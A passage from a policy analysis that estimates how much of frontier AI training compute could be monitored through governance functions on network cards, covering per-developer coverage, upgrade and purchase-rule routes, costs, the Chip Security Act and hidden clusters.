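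### Coverage on each test

The table shows low and high estimates of each developer's contribution, in thousands of H100-equivalents. Each column includes only cards that also passed the tests in the columns to its left.

| | Has an offload card | ...on the back-end | ...independent of the host | ...and reprogrammable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 156–1,743 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0–1,583 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
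| Anthropic | 350–1,190 | 350–952 | 350–952 | 0–952 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0–996 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 100–615 | 100–554 | 0–554 | 0–554 |
| Total | 606–6,127 | 450–1,506 | 350–1,506 | 0–1,506 |
| Coverage | 10–100% | 7–25% | 6–25% | 0–25% |
| Companies that would have to cooperate | 3–7 | 2 | 1–2 | 0–2 |

The range for the first column is wide because it depends on a few undisclosed facts. If Microsoft and Oracle confirmed that every server they rent to OpenAI has a card with a full processor, the low figure would rise from 10% to about 36%. If Google confirmed the same for DeepMind's TPU servers, the low figure would rise by another 26 percentage points. Neither confirmation would require new hardware, so a regulator could narrow the range considerably by asking these companies.

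In the last column, the low figure is zero because Nitro may be too slow to check gradient traffic. The high figure applies if Nitro only has to do a simpler task, such as blocking traffic between certain servers.

The most likely back-end figure is closer to the middle of its range. Suppose Anthropic had about 600,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon, and both Hopper phases of Colossus had BlueField-3 SuperNICs but the GB200s did not. Coverage would then be

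(600,000 + 200,000) ÷ 6,127,000 ≈ 13%.

Colossus probably does not meet the requirement of independence from the host, because its SuperNICs ship with their Arm cores turned off. That leaves Amazon's 600,000, or about 10% of frontier compute.

If every chip SpaceXAI used had come with a BlueField-3 SuperNIC, the company would have added 10 percentage points to back-end coverage. Excluding the compute it probably rented elsewhere lowers this to 9, which is also the most SpaceXAI could have added on the later tests by turning on and locking the cards.

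Uncertainty about DeepMind's compute has a smaller effect. The high figure for the back-end would rise from 25% to 27% if DeepMind had 1.0 million H100-equivalents, and fall to 21% if it had 2.5 million.

### Cards that could push coverage above 25%

The biggest unknown is whether the card that connects Google's TPU pods to each other has a full processor. If it does, counting DeepMind's compute would raise the high estimate for the back-end from 25% to 50%. But the 50% figure would overstate how much training traffic the card could monitor, because traffic inside a pod doesn't pass through it.

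It is also unclear which back-end network cards OpenAI's older Hopper GPUs use. The engineers' paper on OpenAI's network identifies the cards in its GB200 clusters but provides little evidence about those in the older clusters. In Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's chips, there are about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the Hoppers provide about 37% of OpenAI's computing power, or 640,000 H100-equivalents. If they all had BlueField-3 SuperNICs, coverage would rise by 10 percentage points. No source reports that they do, and judging by other large NVIDIA clusters, most of them probably use ConnectX cards.

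The conflicting reports about Abilene matter less. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025. Even if SiliconANGLE was right that the site uses BlueField-3 SuperNICs, including it would add only 4 percentage points to the share of frontier compute the scheme could reach.

### How the definition changes the answer

A scheme that required only a less capable card could reach much more compute. All the figures below are upper estimates, based on the assumption that Nitro is suitable for each task.

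| What the scheme accepts on the back-end network | Upper estimate of coverage |
|---|---|
| Only cards with a full processor | 25% |
| Also the small programmable cores on the ConnectX-8 | 43% |
| Also a function in the firmware of any NVIDIA card | 65% |

The second row adds OpenAI's Blackwell GPUs, assuming that all of them have a ConnectX-8. The third row adds OpenAI's Hopper GPUs and the 80% of Meta's own chips that come from NVIDIA, assuming that NVIDIA also made all of the back-end cards connected to them. That assumption is uncertain for Meta because its networks accept cards from several vendors.

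Both wider definitions drop the requirement for the separate computer that makes a DPU attractive, so the 65% figure should not be quoted as DPU coverage.

A scheme that only controls access to a cluster could skip the back-end test and use front-end cards. Its low estimate would be 8%, from CoreWeave's DPUs and Amazon's Nitro cards. Its high estimate would be 100%, if Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Meta all had suitable front-end cards and SpaceX locked the ones it has. For this kind of scheme, finding out which cards are already installed may be more useful than persuading anyone to buy new ones.

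### The companies that would have to cooperate

Seven American companies ran nearly all of the five developers' compute: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. The US government could therefore, in principle, reach this compute through domestic law, without a treaty.

The estimates of back-end coverage include only Amazon and SpaceX. NVIDIA might not have to take part in the scheme, because SpaceX could program its BlueField-3 cards itself.

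Amazon and SpaceX would have reason to object to an agreement that covered only them, even if it sounds easier to reach than one with seven companies. The two would bear the cost of the checks while Microsoft, Google and Oracle sold unmonitored compute to the same customers. A developer that disliked the checks could move its largest runs to one of those competitors. A scheme that started with Amazon and SpaceX would probably need a way to prevent this, such as requiring the other clouds to report large training runs.

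### Anthropic's split between Amazon and Google

Anthropic is the only one of the five developers whose choice of provider greatly affects back-end coverage. Moving 10% of its December 2025 compute from Google to Amazon would add 119,000 H100-equivalents with Nitro cards, raising back-end coverage by 1.9 percentage points.

| Assumption about Anthropic's compute | Share at Amazon | Contribution to back-end coverage |
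|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 draws 35% of the power; the rest is at Google | 29% | 5.7% |
| Trainium2 draws 52% of the power; the rest is at Google | 46% | 8.8% |
| Trainium2 draws 70% of the power; the rest is at Google | 64% | 12.5% |
| As above, but with some NVIDIA GPUs at Amazon | 80% | 15.5% |
| Everything is at Amazon | 100% | 19.4% |

The first row is probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana alone had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon also has a campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which Anthropic probably uses. Together, these figures suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, or 42% to 59% of its compute. This is the main reason the most likely figure uses 600,000.

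Deals made in 2026 shift the split in both directions. Rainier's Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. In April, Anthropic signed an expansion with Amazon that aimed to bring one gigawatt of Trainium online in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

But Anthropic is also buying TPUs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic was already under way. Broadcom makes the TPUs with Google, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt would power about 600,000 of the seventh-generation chips. At 2.3 H100s each, they would provide

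600,000 × 2.3 ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents,

which is more than all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A gigawatt of Trainium2 would provide only about 750,000, although newer Trainium chips should do better. If both projects finish at around the same time, Amazon's share of Anthropic's compute could fall even while the amount at Amazon doubles.

### Rented compute and the developers' own

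A developer may control the card that is supposed to check it, even if the card passes every test. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 48% of the total compute and rented nearly all of it. The other 52% belonged to Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which got most of their chips from their own corporate groups.

Epoch AI's estimates include about 91,000 H100-equivalents that Meta rented and about 61,000 that SpaceXAI had outside Colossus, probably mostly rented. Counting these as rented would raise the rented share to about 50%.

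Even if every server had a perfect DPU, the developer's own group would run the cards for about half of the compute, a limit that better cards could not remove.

Today's overlap between rented compute and suitable back-end cards is much smaller. In December 2025 it consisted of Anthropic's servers at Amazon, which made up 6% to 16% of the five developers' compute. OpenAI also rented its compute, but its known back-end cards have no full processor. Colossus had the right processors, but the company using it also controlled them.

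That changed in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 is the site with the confirmed BlueField-3 SuperNICs, so a regulator could now ask SpaceX to turn on the SuperNICs' Arm cores and enforce limits on Anthropic. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI, so it has less reason than an investor like Amazon to overlook a violation, but enforcing the limits would put at risk a contract worth $15 billion a year.

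Other deals also make it harder to separate owners of AI chips from renters. Google, one of the largest owners, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Anthropic is moving from renting toward owning by buying TPUs, although another company may still administer the network cards.

The December 2025 estimates cannot simply be updated for these deals. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, of which around 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI. It also expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple during the year. But these figures are partial and for different dates, and adding them could count the same chips twice, once for SpaceX and once for its tenant.

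### Coverage of the world's AI compute

Back-end coverage is about 12% to 14% of all the AI chips in the world. The world total, about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, is much larger than the five developers' total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents and that Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total.

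Amazon again provides most of the coverage. It had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon bought about as much from NVIDIA as Google did, which was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Amazon therefore owned roughly 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or a little more with its older chips. The estimates here use 2.2 million.

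| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all servers | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Colossus | 0.1 million | 0.55 million |
| Total with a full processor on the back-end | 2.3 million | 2.75 million |
| Share of 20 million | 12% | 14% |

The high estimate leaves out smaller clouds that may have bought BlueField-3 SuperNICs with their Hopper servers. Companies outside China other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX own about 17% of the world total, so including their cards could raise the estimate significantly. Nobody has published enough about them to support a number.

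The range is narrower than the 7% to 25% for the five developers, even though much less is known about most of the world's chips. This is because the world total counts every Amazon server, whoever rents it, so it doesn't depend on how Anthropic splits its computing between Amazon and Google. The five-developer total does depend on that split, because the only Amazon servers it counts are those Anthropic uses.

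SpaceXAI matters less in the world total because its chips were 10% of the five developers' compute but only about 3% of the world's. If SpaceX turned on and locked suitable cards in all of Colossus, coverage would rise by 9 percentage points for the five developers' compute but by less than 3 for the world total.

The world total also includes chips that were not yet running, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery. It also does not subtract retired chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. The five developers' 6.1 million was 31% of the chips sold but could have been 38% or 51% of those in use.

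In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, so it lowered the total by around 1 million. The correction was about as large as the combined legal holdings of all companies in China. It barely changed the coverage percentage, but it shows how hard it would be to notice a missing cluster by comparing sales records with known owners.

For a regulator interested in frontier AI, the five developers' total is the better one, because the world total includes chips used to recommend videos, place advertisements and run older models. The world total is more useful to a regulator worried about where the next large developer might come from, since anyone with enough money could rent those chips and use them for training.

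### The size of the uncovered remainder

A scheme could cover 90% of the world's AI compute and still miss all of OpenAI's, which was probably the most held by any developer. The missing 10% would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for OpenAI. A scheme that missed 10% of the five developers' combined compute would miss about 613,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly as much as SpaceXAI had.

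It also matters where the gaps in coverage are, as China's case illustrates. Chinese companies legally hold a share of just over 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is close to Anthropic's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those chips would raise the share in Chinese hands to about 8 or 9%. They are the least likely to be covered, because their buyers broke export rules to get them and would have no reason to install a governance program.

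The gap also includes some of the largest clusters in the world. Even in the high estimate for the back-end, 4.6 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents have no suitable card. This includes all the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use.

The Abilene site shows how much training could happen in one such cluster. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so if the whole site ran at 40% of its peak speed for 60 days, it could perform

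510,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is more than 50 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Full coverage at Amazon and SpaceX would not limit or measure such a run.

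## Raising the share through updates, replacement and purchase rules

The 13% estimate for back-end coverage counts cards that companies had installed by the end of 2025. A regulator could raise that share by having the firmware on installed cards updated, having cards in existing servers replaced, or requiring suitable cards in new servers. Purchase rules could raise it the most because AI companies have not yet built most of the compute they will be running in two years. Today's adoption therefore seriously limits a scheme that has to work next year, but it limits one that can wait until 2029 much less.

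| Route | Back-end coverage it could reach | Who would have to cooperate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware or settings | Up to 25% with full processors, or 65% with functions in NVIDIA's firmware | Amazon and SpaceX; for the 65%, also NVIDIA and the companies that run its cards | Software development |
| Replacing cards | Up to about 65% | The companies that run the clusters, and a card maker | New cards and downtime |
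| Requiring suitable cards in new servers | More than 80% after two years, if all new compute complies | Legislators, card and server makers, and buyers | More expensive servers and a long wait |

The figures for firmware and replacement are upper estimates for the five developers' compute in December 2025.

### New firmware on installed cards

An update could make more of the existing processors useful, but it cannot add a processor to a card that lacks one. If SpaceX turned on and locked the Arm cores in the Hopper part of Colossus, host-independent coverage would rise from about 10% to 13%. Amazon could add a governance function to Nitro in a routine update.

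A governance scheme could reach the ConnectX cards in OpenAI's and Meta's clusters only if NVIDIA wrote and signed the firmware. The operator might then reinstall an older version. Petrie and Aarne describe a defense called rollback protection, in which a device keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses any firmware with a lower one. The operator could also decline to install the update, which they address with a license that expires. The accelerator would stop working unless it received a new license every few months, and each license would specify the oldest firmware version allowed. The equivalent for a network card would be to stop carrying back-end traffic when its license expired.

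Development would be cheap compared with the clusters. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million, including the guarantee processor, a tamper-evident enclosure and software to check workloads. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. A gigawatt of computing equipment and its buildings costs $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and $100 million is about 0.3% of that.

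Petrie and Aarne think deployment could happen within two to four years, through firmware or retrofitted parts, if integration is easy. They call the ease of integration their main uncertainty. If it proves difficult, deployment would have to wait until accelerator designers build the functions into new products.

### Replacing the cards in existing servers

New cards could add full processors to clusters that have none on the back-end network, such as OpenAI's GB200 clusters and Meta's Catalina racks. Replacing all of the NVIDIA back-end cards could raise the share of compute covered to about 65%. Most of the remaining compute is in Google's TPU pods, which card replacement would largely not reach.

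No company sells a card that meets all of Petrie and Aarne's requirements, so there is no price to quote. But it is possible to estimate how much operators might be willing to pay. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. A B200 GPU draws about 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment. One gigawatt can therefore support about 480,000 GPUs, and the cost per GPU is

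$38 billion ÷ 480,000 ≈ $79,000.

The budget would be about $800 to $1,600 per GPU in ordinary circumstances, $4,000 under regulation and $16,000 with strong support. It would have to cover the card, its installation and a share of the secure enclosure. Meta's Catalina has two back-end cards per GPU, so the budget there would have to cover both.

Downtime would probably cost less than the cards. Spread over four years, $79,000 per GPU is about $54 a day, so shutting a cluster down for a week would waste about $380 for each GPU. A developer in a close race with competitors might value the lost week much more highly.

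Finding a suitable replacement card would be harder. The BlueField-3 SuperNIC is too slow to replace a ConnectX-8. A BlueField-4 would be fast enough, but it is expensive and a GB200 tray would need four of them. In a GB300 tray, the new card would also have to provide the PCIe switching that the ConnectX-8 does, and in OpenAI's largest clusters it would have to support the MRC protocol.

The hyperscalers' custom network hardware and protocols are another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne think replacing these with a governed version would probably be possible but costly. Amazon has put its own Nitro cards in NVIDIA's racks, but few companies have such a card ready.

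### Why replaceable cards also make evasion easier

If a server accepts another company's card, a governed card is easier both to install and to remove. Hyperscalers already install their own DPUs instead of NVIDIA's in such servers for commercial reasons.

The encryption in Petrie and Aarne's design would stop an operator from removing just a few cards, because servers without the keys could not read gradients from the governed servers. But an operator that replaced every card would have a working cluster outside the scheme.

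Preventing this would require a safeguard that doesn't depend on the card. Inspectors could seal the servers and check the seals, or NVIDIA could write GPU firmware that refused to run without a governed card. The firmware would be more reliable than occasional visits, but it would make the scheme depend on NVIDIA's help. Replaceable cards are therefore most useful when the operator cooperates or inspections are regular, and are a weakness when the operator is determined to evade the scheme.

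### Requiring suitable cards in new servers

A purchase rule could reach the developers that have no suitable back-end cards today. It would also spread the development cost over many machines. Divided among a million GPUs, $100 million is $100 each. But card makers would have to produce a suitable product, and cloud companies would have to give up or modify their own designs. Foreign buyers might also distrust hardware that another country's regulator could control remotely.

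The rule would have to cover more than NVIDIA's products. Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For these chips, a rule about network cards would cover only the traffic that leaves a pod, so the regulator might also need a rule for the connections inside the pod.

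The speed at which a purchase rule raises coverage depends on how fast the total stock of compute grows. If the stock doubles every T months, it is 2^(t/T) times as large after t months. The old hardware has not grown, so its share has fallen to 2^(−t/T). If all new hardware complies, the compliant share is

1 − 2^(−t/T).

Epoch AI found that the computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, which gives a doubling time, T, of about 10 months. After 24 months, the compliant share would be 1 − 2^(−2.4), or 81%.

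A newer Epoch AI estimate, from October 2026, gives a T of 9 months, which raises the result to 84%. The estimate is based on the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not on the total stock, but the stock would eventually grow at the same rate if the trend continued. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for the growth of the world's stock in 2025 and of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025.

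| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per year | T | Share after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips since 2019 | 2.3 times | 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| New capacity since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| World stock in 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 6 months | 75% | 94% | 98% |

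The share would rise fastest at the fastest-growing developers, which are also the ones a regulator is likely to care about most.

But the formula assumes that growth continues and that every buyer complies. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, the compliant share after two years would be 60% instead of 84%. If growth did not slow but a third of new compute were exempt, the share would be 56%. Buyers could also lower the share by stocking up on old hardware before the rule took effect, while retiring old chips would raise it.

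A scheme that covers a high percentage of computing power can also leave a large amount uncovered. If the rule had taken effect at the end of 2025, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then would have stayed outside the scheme until their owners retired or upgraded them.

Time in the formula also runs only from the date the rule takes effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the functions to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new accelerators would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034. With a doubling time of 9 months, each two-year delay would make the stock of old hardware about six times as large.

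A separate network card could shorten the wait, because its maker would not have to redesign the accelerator. A rule would also work faster if it applied to every new server from a fixed date rather than only to the next generation of chips. Epoch AI found that older NVIDIA generations still provide about half of the company's total computing power four years after they are introduced, partly because NVIDIA keeps selling them for some time.

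### The Chip Security Act

No known law requires governance functions in network cards, though such a requirement is hard to rule out for every country and technical standard. In the United States, the closest bill is probably the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to prevent smuggling, and it is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate may include in its annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress should publish the final text in December 2026.

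A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products, to show whether someone had diverted them. On-site audits or a signal that reveals a chip's location could satisfy this requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the bill, criticizes it for setting slow deadlines and not requiring surprise inspections (Rehman, 2026).

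Neither option requires a new function in the network card. A card could help send the location signal, but because it is replaceable, the signal might prove only the card's location and not the GPU's. The act would also not help check what the chips compute. It covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, whereas 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

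The bill's reception suggests that a broader rule would meet resistance. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. A network card that monitored training would be much harder to build than a location signal, so the industry's objections to a broader rule would probably be stronger and better founded.

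### Old and hidden hardware

A purchase rule would not cover existing hardware. For that, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by registration and random inspections. Owners might also have to return some chips for retrofitting. They expect the census to find the vast majority of relevant chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold them, but doubt that it could prove that no government had a secret data center.

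*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that such hidden capacity is where an international agreement is most likely to fail. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored facilities, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. Governance functions on network cards help only with the first.

Monitoring known facilities should remain possible even if dangerous training comes to need less compute, since inspectors could cut off the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips should also remain possible, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and their memory. But smaller clusters are harder to find. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and normally has large cooling equipment visible from space. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or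 a hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

The computing power of a cluster near this limit is considerable. Running at 40% of its peak speed for 60 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform

10,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations,

about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The hidden cluster would pass the lowest limit in about a day and a half but would need four years to reach the highest. The importance of hidden capacity therefore depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limit.

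The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. But they also cannot rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's experience supports some caution about satellite images, because Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

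Public information about data centers is improving. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI database that covered 15% of the world's AI chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the compute in use, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not yet cataloged. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records.

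The largest gap in a DPU-based scheme is, for now, chips that well-known companies run without a suitable card, rather than hidden chips. If back-end coverage is 13%, about 5.3 million of the five developers' H100-equivalents are in this group. Hidden chips would become the largest gap only after purchase rules or replacements had brought most of these known clusters into the scheme.

Even then, a developer with a small secret cluster might need a monitored one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator could develop a prohibited training method in secret and then use it for a large run on monitored chips. Checks on the monitored cluster could catch this, but only if they examined how the model was learning. A card that only limited which servers could communicate would let the run proceed.
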